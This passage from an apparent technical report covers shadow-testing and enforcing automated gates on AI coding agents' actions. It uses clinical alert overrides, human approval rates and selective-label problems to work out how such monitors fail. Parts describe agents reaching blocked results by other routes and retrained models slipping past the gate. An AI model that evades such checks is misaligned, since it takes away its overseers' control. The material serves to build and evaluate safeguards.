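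Users can also avoid the gate altogether. Trębacz and colleagues report that frequent approval prompts led Codex users to switch to full access, which removes the sandbox's restrictions, or to write very broad rules. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with "python". Those users were reacting to prompts rather than an automatic gate, but a gate with many false positives could have the same effect, much as clinicians work around disruptive alerts. The team should track how many sessions run with the gate off and how many actions skip it under users' own rules. If both numbers rise while the denial rate falls, the gate is checking a smaller share of the agent's actions.

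The agent may also change if a developer trains a new model with the gate active, because the model learns from the denials. It may learn to check who owns a folder before deleting it, and so propose fewer unacceptable actions. But training with a gate tends to remove the errors that the gate catches and leave the ones it misses, so the new model could have a lower block rate and a higher miss rate. Because the block rate can fall in either case, reviewers need to label a fresh random sample of the actions that the gate allowed after each new model.

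## What clinical alerts show about overrides, fatigue and hard stops

For decades, hospitals have used software that warns a person about a risky action but lets them decide whether to go ahead. An action gate does much the same when it refers an action to someone, and the referral is useful only if that person reads it and answers correctly. Shadow mode can't test whether people will do so, because nobody receives the referrals.

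Suppose a patient takes warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and a doctor orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. According to Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, patients who take both are much more likely to have bleeding complications. The ordering software detects the combination and shows a warning. The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or proceed, often after picking a reason such as "will monitor" from a list. Proceeding is an override, which is a person's decision to go ahead despite an alert or a denial.

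### How often doctors override alerts

Doctors override most drug-interaction alerts. The meta-analysis *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) put the pooled rate at 90% across 16 studies. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated the rate at 79.8%, with a 95% interval of 73.0% to 86.7%. Individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, so neither average reliably predicts the rate at a particular hospital.

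If every override meant a false alarm, at least four in five of these alerts would be worthless. Some researchers have checked by having pharmacists or doctors compare overrides with patients' charts and published guidelines. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, collected 23 studies of overrides. One of them, by Nanji and colleagues, covered several types of alert in outpatient care:

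| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy to the drug | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Interaction between drugs | 60% | 12% | 53 |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for weak kidneys | 78% | 12% | 69 |
| Duplicate of a current drug | 29% | 82% | 5 |
| Drug not on the preferred list | 85% | 57% | 37 |

The last column multiplies the override rate by the share of overrides judged inappropriate. The override rate alone doesn't distinguish allergy alerts from kidney alerts, because doctors overrode both almost equally often. But nearly all the allergy overrides were judged appropriate, while nearly all the kidney overrides were judged inappropriate.

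Results also vary widely for a single type of alert. In two studies of intensive care units, doctors overrode 92% and about 87% of interaction alerts. Reviewers judged 82% of the overrides appropriate in the first study and none in the second. The alerts or the reviewers' criteria may have differed. Reviewers in these studies generally agreed with each other (kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.97), but those within a study applied the same criteria, so their agreement doesn't help explain the difference between studies.

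A doctor's stated reason for an override is weak evidence too. "Will monitor" is among the most common reasons, and reviewers have often accepted it. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) cites a study that found signs of monitoring in only 36% of the cases where the prescriber had promised it.

### Why an override rate is not a false-positive rate

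An override rate mixes the quality of the alerts with the quality of people's judgement:

override rate = precision × share of correct alerts overridden + (1 − precision) × share of wrong alerts overridden.

Suppose a gate refers 100 actions to people, who let 75 of them proceed. It could be that 25 referrals were correct and people judged every case correctly. It could also be that 90 referrals were correct and people overrode 66 of those, along with 9 of the 10 wrong ones. The gate needs better rules in the first case but better reviewers in the second, where loosening the rules would make matters worse.

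If reviewers never made mistakes, their override rate would equal the share of flags that are wrong, which can be far higher than the false-positive rate. The gate in the first table of this report had a false-positive rate of 5%, but perfect reviewers would have overridden 75% of its flags.

An alert and its override can also both be right. A drug interaction can be real, and the doctor may still decide that the patient needs both drugs. With agents, the user's answer can change what is authorised. If a gate refers an unrequested force-push to the user and the user approves it, the push was unauthorised until that approval. Counting the approval as a false positive would penalise the gate for a correct referral.

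What counts as an override depends on when researchers look. Some count only the button the doctor clicks in the warning window. Others also search the chart for later changes, such as a lower dose an hour after the doctor dismissed the warning. Hussain and colleagues found three studies that used both methods:

| Study | Acceptance by clicks | Acceptance including later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Woods and colleagues | 26% | 41% |
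| Slight and colleagues | 40% | 66% |
| McCoy and colleagues | 18% | 47% |

The second method gives rates about twice as high on average, but it may also credit the alert with changes the doctor would have made anyway. A team that logs referrals faces the same choice. A user may approve a deletion and interrupt the agent two seconds later, or refuse a command and then approve a slightly reworded one. So the log should record both the user's first answer and what finally happened to the action.

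### What alert fatigue might be

People often blame high override rates on alert fatigue, in which people become less likely to respond appropriately to alerts as they see more of them. The idea predates electronic prescribing, and Hussain and colleagues trace it to research on false alarms in aviation and nuclear power. They mention a 1997 plane crash that investigators linked to such fatigue. Controllers had switched off a minimum-altitude alarm because it went off falsely so often.

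Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible mechanisms of alert fatigue. One is cognitive overload, in which people's work is too heavy or too complex for them to sort useful alerts from useless ones. The other is desensitisation, in which people stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. A further explanation is that many alerts are irrelevant and people have learned to ignore those.

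Each explanation predicts a different pattern of responses. If the cause is overload, responses to every kind of alert should get worse on busy days and recover on quiet ones. If it is desensitisation, familiar alerts should get less attention than new ones, even on the same afternoon. If it is irrelevance, we should see people ignoring the poor types of alert and still heeding the good ones, which is closer to sensible behaviour than to fatigue. The remedies also differ, since spreading referrals among more people would help with overload but do little about a rule that is usually wrong.

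*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, found that alert fatigue had several causes, including bad timing, irrelevance, time pressure and alerts aimed at the wrong role. One clinician described opening a chart for a specific purpose and being asked to update something else. Some participants felt less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them. Reviewers who say they aren't tired of a gate's referrals may likewise have stopped relying on them because the referrals are useless.

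Researchers seldom measure fatigue directly. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one reported how it measured alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System* (Chen, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) found that only about 15% of randomised trials of alerts measured fatigue or asked users about it.

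Ray and colleagues use data from Nanji and colleagues to show why the cause of overrides matters. If exhausted doctors were dismissing everything, they would override all types of alert at similar rates, but the rates in that study differed widely by type. The doctors may instead have chosen badly which alerts to ignore, perhaps because they underestimated the danger of drug interactions. If so, showing fewer alerts would help less than stating the danger more clearly, and could remove warnings that patients need.

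They propose looking for a statistically significant, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences such as seasonal workload. They describe this approach as hypothetical and in need of testing. For a gate, suppose reviewers refuse 80% of the unacceptable actions referred to them in the first month. If that share drops to 60% and stays there while the mix of cases is unchanged, they are probably fatigued. If the override rate rises from 70% to 85% because somebody added a noisy rule, but reviewers still refuse 80% of the unacceptable actions, they are coping and the rule needs fixing.

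A baseline is difficult to establish because doctors who see a hospital's new alert already receive dozens of others. Only 6 of the 106 trials that Chen and colleagues reviewed reported which other alerts were in use. Developers who have clicked through thousands of permission prompts may likewise be fatigued before a gate sends them its first action to review.

### What helps

Hussain and colleagues compared alert designs by how often prescribers changed an order after receiving advice. Across 22 studies that measured this, prescribers accepted 39% of the advice shown in pop-up windows that interrupted their work, and 62% of the advice delivered in other ways. Tailoring alerts to people's roles was the only alternative that appeared to raise acceptance. In four of the studies, the software sent the alert to a pharmacist, who decided whether to raise it with the prescriber.

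Pharmacists may do better for several reasons. They pass on only the relevant alerts to the prescriber. They know more about doses, and doctors are used to taking their advice. They also word their warnings more politely than pop-ups are worded. But the comparison is across different hospitals and different kinds of alert, and it includes only seven alternatives to pop-ups, so we can't tell from it how much each of these reasons contributes.

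Tiering, which displays severe alerts more forcefully than mild ones, has less support. Hussain and colleagues cite a study in which it increased compliance, but tiered pop-ups did not stand out in their comparison across studies. Tiering can work only if severity is ranked correctly. If a gate ranks severity by batch size, it would present mistakenly deleting one production database to the reviewer as a minor action.

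The evidence on retiring or rewriting weak alerts is mixed too, and hospitals find it hard to justify switching off anything that might prevent harm. Poly and colleagues suggest starting with the types that doctors are mostly right to override, such as allergy and duplicate-drug alerts. But removing a whole type would also remove some useful alerts. In the table above, doctors accepted about 23 of every 100 allergy alerts, and some of those probably prevented a reaction. A narrower change would be to suppress the alert when the patient has already taken the drug without trouble, which is one of the most common reasons doctors give for overriding it. For an action gate, the equivalent is to name a storage bucket as trusted.

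In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians asked for alerts they could batch, defer or switch off for themselves. Batching suits an agent that can work on something else while it waits. Personal settings are riskier for a safeguard, because the person who finds a rule annoying may be the one whose agent keeps breaking it.

Interruptive alerts can still be useful. They annoy people and often fail, but the evidence for quieter alerts is even weaker. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reports that interruptive alerts are the only type supported by randomised trials.

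### The trial of a near-hard stop

If people override warnings, a designer may want to use a hard stop instead, an alert that prevents the user from continuing or makes it very difficult. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began a randomised trial of one at two Philadelphia hospitals in August 2006. The alert targeted the combination of warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which Strom called one of the very few interactions "that have been shown to matter".

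The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians, to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the combination, as was the hospitals' usual practice. In the other group, the software refused the order. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* reports that clinicians could get past the refusal by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems, or by phoning the pharmacy. The researchers called the refusal a "nearly" hard stop because clinicians had these two ways around it.

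They counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug that had triggered the alert within ten minutes.

| | Near-hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Desired responses | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Drug reordered within ten minutes | 83 (42.8%) | 128 (86.5%) |

The hard stop changed prescribing far more than the pharmacists' calls did, though clinicians still reordered the drug after more than 40% of alerts. But four patients in the hard-stop group had to wait for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The hospitals' ethics board ended the trial in February 2007, after six of the planned seven months. Penn Medicine says none of the four patients came to harm.

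The board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the stop was so obviously beneficial that denying it to the control group would be unethical. It let the trial go ahead only with monitoring for harm, and that monitoring led to the early end.

Four delays in 194 alerts is about 2%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 0.8% to 5.2%. At the usual-practice rate, there would have been about 26 desired responses instead of 111. The stop therefore changed about 85 more decisions and caused four delays, or one delay for every 21 changed decisions. Whether those changes justified the delays depends on how many of the 85 patients would otherwise have bled, which the trial did not measure.

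Its main measure also counted a refusal as a success whenever the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, even if the patient needed it. At least some of the four delays may therefore be among the 111 desired responses. An enforcement trial for an action gate would make the same mistake if it counted every abandoned action as a danger avoided.

A silent run could not have revealed the delays, since every order would have gone through. Reviewers could have used the logged alerts to establish that some of those patients needed both drugs, but they would have had to guess how long a busy resident would take to phone the pharmacy. The designers had foreseen one legitimate use of the combination and provided an easy way past the alert for it, but other legitimate uses had to go through the slower route. Rules for agents have the same gap whenever the people who write them miss an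 exception.

### Benefits and workarounds elsewhere

In 2018, Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 articles on hard stops, which they defined as alerts that either block an action entirely or let it proceed only if a third party overrides the block. A soft stop lets the user continue after giving a reason.

TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports that 11 of the 15 studies in the review that measured how care was delivered found an improvement, as did half of those that measured patients' health. The benefits included fewer blood clots in trauma patients and fewer unnecessary scans for back pain. Four studies compared hard stops directly with soft ones. Three favoured the hard stop, and the fourth found no difference in how promptly staff renewed orders for restraining patients. None of the four compared rates of adverse events, so the review can't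 show whether the advantage of a hard stop over a soft one outweighs the risk of delay. Hussain and colleagues cite the same review for cases in which a hard stop kept patients from getting potentially life-saving treatment in time.

Three of the ten studies that asked about users' experience reported poor acceptance and staff working around the stop. One hospital required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template, but doctors avoided the template and documentation did not increase. In another study, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false values to stay below the threshold for the stop. In a third, doctors clicked the fastest way through a compulsory pain assessment even when that produced contradictory records. In the third study, and possibly the second, the stop made the data worse as well as failing to change behaviour.

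Hard stops were better received where hospitals involved users, revised the design several times and responded quickly to complaints, or where the stop rarely appeared. ISMP's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023), from a medication-safety newsletter, also recommends involving doctors and pharmacists in the decision to introduce one.

Doctors override an alert less often when overriding it takes more work, whether or not the alert is right. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a hospital system that made doctors phone the laboratory to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests. They called after only 3% of the alerts, and the hospital avoided $183,586 in costs over two years. That figure doesn't subtract the cost of the doctors' time on the phone. Some of the other 97% of repeats may also have been necessary, since a doctor with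 a good reason to repeat a test could still have decided that the call wasn't worth making.

### How people answer an agent's permission prompts

Before gates such as auto mode, a coding agent's main safeguard was to ask the user. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Approving a prompt lets the action go ahead, as overriding an alert does, but a permission prompt isn't a warning. It appears because a type of command needs approval, even if nothing about the command looks wrong. If 2% of commands are unacceptable, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of them, so the 97% rate doesn't show whether users review prompts carefully.

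When Claude Code presents a plan, users reject it 39% of the time. Anthropic sees the contrast with single commands as a sign that users approve commands out of habit. The rejections show that people engage with some of the agent's questions. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command does, and a user may reject a plan because another approach would be better, without seeing any danger in it.

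Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence, because Anthropic knew the right answer to the one dangerous prompt planted in each session. The testers, hired through a research vendor, knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Anthropic's published totals are enough to compare their answers with auto mode's verdicts on the same commands:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
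|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The commands that the gate misclassified were apparently harder for people to judge too.

Testers also refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This resembles the fall in appropriate responses that Ray and colleagues propose as a measure of fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different testers rather than the same testers over time. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when each tester would see the command,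 but auto mode's flat rate suggests that the later commands weren't harder.

Fatigue explains only part of the result. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so they would still have missed most of them if fewer prompts had kept them as alert as they were at the start. Perhaps they didn't understand the commands, didn't expect danger in a test, or had learned from years of other prompts to always say yes. Showing fewer prompts would not fix any of these problems alone.

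### How far the experiment carries over

The testers were paid to work on code that wasn't theirs, in an environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Developers protecting their own production database may read more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being watched, which should have made them more careful than someone working alone with an agent late in the afternoon.

Each tester got only one planted command, so the 1,053 answers are independent and the 95% interval for the testers' rate is narrow, at about 12% to 16%. But this also means no tester could learn from an earlier mistake, whereas a developer who has once approved something disastrous will probably look harder at the next prompt.

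The experiment also included only commands that should have been blocked, so a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode's 89% is impressive only because the gate lets most ordinary work through, and the evidence for that comes from other tests, which have the gaps described earlier. A fairer comparison would have included acceptable commands and counted how many the testers and the gate each refused.

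Anthropic makes the gate, commissioned the study and published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. If the people who wrote the planted commands had the classifier's rules in mind, the gate had an advantage. A modest bias of that kind would not reverse a margin of 800 commands to 6, but another set of commands could easily have given a figure well below 89%.

Anthropic's second comparison used the model-graded real sessions mentioned earlier, all of which its safety systems had flagged for review. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that did serious harm (7 or more out of 10) without an explicit request, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions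 and 3% of auto mode sessions, the rates among all sessions would be 0.063% and 0.072%, giving auto mode the slightly higher rate. Anthropic gives no flagging rates, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment.

Developers also work around permission prompts, much like the doctors who avoided the chemotherapy template. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have turned on the mode that bypasses permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. The share of users with a rule that allows shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Users can't refuse an action if they never see a prompt, so prompts protect them less in ordinary use than any rate measured on people who saw one would suggest.

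### What follows for gates that refer actions to people

Up to now, a referral has counted as a flag that stops the action. It does stop it, but only until somebody answers. Let *b* be the gate's false-negative rate, *f* the share of unacceptable actions that it refers to a person, and *q* the chance that the person refuses one of them. The share of unacceptable actions that end up running is

*b* + *f*(1 − *q*).

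The gate in the first table missed 20% of unacceptable actions and flagged the other 80%. The result depends on what it does with those flags and on who answers them:

| Bad referrals that people refuse | Gate blocks every flag | Gate blocks half and refers half | Gate refers every flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 20% | 55% | 89% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 80% | 20% | 28% | 36% |

If a gate referred every action it flagged to reviewers who were no better than Anthropic's testers, 89% of unacceptable actions would get through, but the false-negative rate in the gate's shadow log would still be 20%.

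Reviewers of referrals should do better than that. At the precision in the first table, about one referral in four would concern a real problem, compared with one prompt in 50 if the agent asked about all 1,000 actions. A referral can also show what looks wrong, unlike an ordinary permission prompt. But a gate will tend to refer the cases that are difficult for it, and the testers did worst on the commands that auto mode got wrong. The team has to get the value of *q* from its own reviewers.

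Referral has a clear advantage for acceptable actions, because each of the 49 false positives in the same table would cause a short wait instead of the loss of a piece of work. At 30 seconds each, all 65 referrals would take a little over half an hour per 1,000 actions, if someone is there to answer them. Otherwise the agent has to wait, as the patients in Philadelphia did, and an overnight job may have made no progress by morning.

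A team should therefore reserve referral for actions that are often legitimate and that a particular person can judge, and block the few that are hardly ever legitimate. Choosing that person corresponds to role tailoring in clinical alerts. A developer who wants the build to pass is a poor judge of whether to delete a shared folder, but the folder's owner can decide quickly. The owner will take longer to reach, so asking them makes sense mainly for serious actions.

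A block also needs a quick override that applies only to the blocked action. Auto mode treats sending code or secrets outside the organisation as a hard denial, which the user can't override by agreeing to it. Someone with a good reason has to run the command by hand or switch to another mode, and switching removes the gate from everything else the agent does until the user remembers to switch back. Auto-review's single-use override carries less risk of leaving the gate off.

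Auto mode hands over to the user after three blocks in a row, so the sessions in which the agent has been most persistent move from an automated reviewer, which stopped 89% of the planted commands, to a human one. Human testers stopped 13.6%. A user who has just seen three denials has reason to pay attention and may do far better than the testers did, but may still approve out of habit if the screen shows the usual prompt with the usual "yes" button. It would be safer to show the three blocked actions along with the new one and make the user choose between them.

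The team can use Anthropic's method to measure *q* before relying on it, by occasionally planting a referral whose text describes a dangerous action but whose command does nothing. It should tell reviewers that such tests occur but not when, and mix in acceptable cases so that refusing everything doesn't earn a perfect score. Detecting a drop from 80% to 60% in correct refusals takes about 80 planted cases in each period. A small team would need months to collect that many without flooding its reviewers, and so many tests could change how carefully people read. If reviewers started at 80%, about ten cases in each period would usually be enough to detect a drop by about two-thirds, like the one among Anthropic's testers.

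## Deciding to enforce, in stages, and measuring afterwards

Enforcement is worthwhile if the harm it prevents outweighs the work it interrupts. Suppose agents propose 100,000 actions, of which 0.1% are dangerous, and the gate has auto mode's published error rates, missing 17% of dangerous actions and blocking 0.4% of acceptable ones. The gate stops 83 of the 100 dangerous actions, along with about 400 of the 99,900 acceptable ones. Its precision is 17%, so about five in six of its denials are wrong. Enforcement is still worthwhile if preventing one harm matters more than avoiding about five false blocks, because the gate makes 4.8 false blocks for each dangerous action it stops.

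### Working out the break-even point

To repeat the calculation with other numbers, let *H* be the average cost of a harm and *C* the average cost of a false block. Let *w* be the share of stopped harms that happen anyway, because the agent reaches the same result by another route. With *p*, *a* and *b* as before, enforcement pays if

*H*/*C* > (1 − *p*)*a* / (*p*(1 − *b*)(1 − *w*)).

| Assumptions | Harms prevented | False blocks | Break-even *H*/*C* |
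|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence 0.1%, misses 17%, false positives 0.4% | 83 | 400 | 4.8 |
| Misses 30%, false positives 0.54% | 70 | 539 | 7.7 |
| The same, and 30% of stopped harms recur | 49 | 539 | 11 |
| The same, and prevalence is 0.01% | 4.9 | 540 | 110 |

The second row uses the unfavourable end of the 95% interval for each error rate, which is pessimistic because both rates are unlikely to be that bad at once. The 30% in the third row is roughly what auto mode's miss rate would produce if every blocked agent made two more independent attempts. None of these changes matters as much as prevalence, which is also the hardest input to estimate because the estimate depends on the few dangerous actions that reviewers find among thousands of allowed ones.

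A false block usually wastes little time. Anthropic says it leads to a single retry, after which the agent usually finds another way. But some false blocks end an overnight job. If nine in ten waste a minute and the tenth wastes an hour, the average loss is 6.9 minutes. Blocking is then worthwhile only if a prevented harm is worth more than 33 minutes of somebody's time in the first row, and nearly 13 hours in the last.

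The average harm is harder to estimate. If one of the 83 stopped actions would have caused a loss of 1,000 hours and the others an hour each, the average is about 13 hours, and nearly all of it comes from one action that might not occur next month. A team in that position is using the gate as insurance and should consider whether it could absorb a 1,000-hour loss. The gate's overhead also counts against it. A one-second check on each of 100,000 actions adds about 28 hours of waiting, though mostly for the agents.

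### What the gate replaces

These sums compare the gate with no check at all. If the gate replaces approval prompts, the team should subtract the dangerous actions that people were already stopping. Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. Users like them would stop about 14 of the 100 dangerous actions, so the gate would prevent about 69 more harms than they would.

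Suppose instead that a careful reviewer reads every command for ten seconds and stops 95 of the 100 dangerous ones. Reading 100,000 commands takes 278 hours, while handling the gate's 400 false blocks takes 46. Replacing the reviewer with the gate saves 232 hours but lets through 12 more dangerous commands, which makes sense only if each one does less harm than losing about 19 hours of work. A dangerous command that touches a production database probably does more harm than that.

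Anthropic draws the same distinction, calling a 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who skip permission checks but arguably a regression for people who approve every action carefully. Some users already divide their work this way. Vorwerck describes a cloud engineer at Gusto who uses auto mode for most tasks but checks each call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. At Nuro, a self-driving company, an engineer leaves auto mode when the agent is about to post comments on a colleague's code.

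The time saved can be large where approval prompts were frequent. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. In their illustrative snapshot, 720 actions would have prompted the user under manual approval, and only 3 did under Auto-review.

### Promoting one rule at a time

A gate can pass the break-even test overall even if one of its rules fails. The figures below are an invented breakdown of the 83 correct stops and 400 false blocks.

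| Rule | Dangerous actions stopped | False blocks | False blocks per dangerous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending secrets outside the company | 30 | 15 | 0.5 |
| Deleting shared data | 40 | 85 | 2.1 |
| Pushing code to an unlisted repository | 13 | 300 | 23 |

If preventing one harm is worth ten false blocks, enforcing all three rules gives a net gain of 830 − 400 = 430, while enforcing only the first two gives 700 − 100 = 600. The third rule should stay in shadow mode until someone has listed the company's own repositories. It caught only 13 dangerous actions, but even allowing for chance in that small count, it would make at least 13 false blocks for each dangerous action it stopped.

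Severity and reversibility affect *H*, so they also affect the order. The first rules to promote are those that guard against severe, irreversible harm and rarely flag legitimate work. Rules against reversible harm can wait, because the team has an easier option, which is to notice the mistake and undo it. Promoting rules one at a time also makes faults easier to trace. If a team turns on five rules on Monday and agents finish fewer tasks on Tuesday, any of the five could be the cause.

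AWS supports this approach by giving each policy its own mode. A new policy is active unless its author chooses log-only mode, so forgetting that field puts an untested policy straight into enforcement. The order of promotion also matters for exceptions. A request needs at least one policy that permits it, and any active policy that forbids it will block it. Promoting a "forbid" policy can therefore only add denials, which its shadow log has already recorded. Promoting a "permit" policy can let through requests that the system used to deny, and the log can't show what those requests would have done.

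A gate that uses a single model has no separate rules to switch on. But if it outputs the rule behind each verdict, the surrounding program can enforce only the verdicts based on rules the team has moved out of shadow mode.

### Four stages

Each rule can move through four stages, with limits the team set in its pass criteria before the run. Uber uses a similar sequence of shadow mode, limited rollout and full use, but without the step in which people see the verdicts.

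| Stage | Reasons to halt | Rollback | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The gate misses planted cases or flags an important workflow every time | Fix the rule and start a new run | None needed, since every action runs |
| Warning or referral | People approve too many planted dangerous actions, or referrals wait too long | Return the rule to shadow mode | The person who receives the referral, then the rule's owner |
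| Enforcement in a random share of sessions | Agents finish fewer tasks than the limit allows, or a wrong denial does serious damage | Return new sessions to shadow mode and deal separately with those that have had a denial | A single-use override, then the rule's owner |
| Full enforcement | A labelled error rate crosses its limit, or more sessions run with the gate off | The same, one group of users at a time | The same, with a deadline for the owner's answer |

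In the second stage, warnings suit reversible actions and referrals suit serious ones. A warning lets the action proceed with almost no disruption, while a referral holds it until somebody answers. Many flagged actions still run either way, so the team can see what they did.

In the third stage, randomising enforcement by session shows how denials change agents' work. Enforcing on a small share of sessions is enough to find gross faults but reveals little about rare dangers. With 5% of the 100,000 actions, the team would expect about 20 false blocks and 4 correct stops. If those actions came from 200 sessions, a workflow that appears in one session in a hundred would have a 13% chance of being absent.

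Checking the results repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. If the team applies a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm five times as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. More simply, the team can compare task completion on dates fixed in advance and halt immediately only for individual events, such as a denial that leaves a system half-migrated.

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare releases some changes to its free customers first and moves more slowly with the most critical groups. A gate's owner could likewise begin enforcing with teams that build internal tools. Teams running production systems would then wait longer for protection, even though they have the most to lose from an unchecked agent as well as from a false block. Enforcing the few rules against irreversible harm for every team from the first day makes that delay easier to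 accept.

An appeal needs an override, so that the user can continue working, and a review by the rule's owner, who decides whether the denial was wrong and, if so, changes the rule for everyone. Without the review, users will keep overriding the same mistake. In Codex, according to OpenAI, the user overrides a denial by picking the action from a list of up to ten recent denials in the conversation. A rule that users can't override needs an owner who answers quickly, because patients in the Philadelphia trial waited up to three days for drugs they needed. Appeals are a poor measure of the false-positive rate because many people will find a workaround rather than file one.

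### Rehearsing the rollback

A switch that turns a rule off is also untested software. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was rolling out a larger memory buffer to help its firewall protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. Its engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing new firewall rules did not support the larger buffer, and they turned the tool off because it had no effect on customers' traffic (Cloudflare, 2025).

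The buffer change had gone out gradually, but the command to turn off the tool went to the whole network within seconds. The command used a "killswitch" that had worked in several earlier incidents, but nobody had ever used it on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules, as this one's was. The software skipped the rule correctly, but a faulty line of code that had been there for years then looked for the results the rule would have produced, and the software crashed. The errors lasted about 25 minutes and affected websites that accounted for about 28% of the HTTP traffic Cloudflare serves.

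The engineers had, in effect, switched off a set of rules in shadow mode. A team should therefore rehearse turning off each type of rule, in each mode, on a few sessions before it depends on the switch. Cloudflare has since built a system that releases configuration changes gradually and automatically reverses them if it detects errors. If Cloudflare's software can't read a new configuration, it keeps the last one that worked, and fails open or closed only if there is none. In April 2026, more than 200 Cloudflare staff practised using emergency access in a drill.

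Agents complicate a return to shadow mode in two ways. An agent may retry an action that the gate denied earlier in the session, and the retry will succeed if the gate has since returned to shadow mode. The team should end such sessions or keep enforcing in them until they finish. The team also has to know what will protect users once the gate is off. Auto mode sets aside users' broadest "allow" rules, but Anthropic notes that those rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. If a user had allowed every Python command, those commands would then run without a check or a prompt.

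### What the team stops seeing

In shadow mode every flagged action runs, so reviewers can find out what it did. Once the gate blocks those actions, reviewers lose that evidence. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, a term that Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains it with an example from a company that made very small loans. Loan officers decided who got a loan, and the company wanted to know whether a model would decide better. Repayment records showed who was right when the model would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, but not when the model would have approved a loan that an officer had refused, because that loan was never made.

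The same asymmetry applies when a new version replaces the gate. Reviewers can examine the extra actions a stricter version would block, because those actions are running today, but they can't see the outcomes of the extra actions a looser version would allow, because the current gate stops them. If the looser version would allow 100 of the 483 actions in the example above, anywhere from 0 to 100 of them could be harmful, and outcome data alone can't narrow that range.

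Training a gate on the actions it allowed is riskier still. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that repeated retraining of this kind can end arbitrarily far from the right model. In the paper's example, one group makes up 90% of the population and another makes up 10%. Everyone in both groups has a good outcome, so the right model would accept everyone. But if the first model accepts only the small group, its new training data contains good outcomes from that group and no outcomes from the large one. Retraining then makes the model favor the small group as strongly as its settings allow, and it keeps rejecting 90% of people. Retraining could likewise reinforce a gate's initial rule of blocking all uploads, even with no harmful uploads in its data.

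As a remedy, Valdrighi and colleagues assume the worst about each rejected case, within a range known to contain the true chance of a good outcome. This limits how far the retrained model can be from the right one, and a narrower range gives a tighter limit. In simulated lending, the method did nearly as well as training with every outcome visible.

Missing labels are easier to recover for a gate than for a lender, because a reviewer can often tell from the request and the proposed command whether the command was within the authorization scope, whereas a loan application doesn't show whether the applicant will repay. Expert review of denials, under the same labelling protocol as before, therefore recovers most of the missing labels. It works less well when the label depends on what the command would have touched, as with a wildcard deletion. Running the blocked command in a disposable copy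 of the workspace can settle many of those cases, though it won't show what an outside service would have done. Enforcement affects the miss-rate estimate less, because allowed actions still run and reviewers can sample them as they did in shadow mode.

### Letting a few flagged actions through

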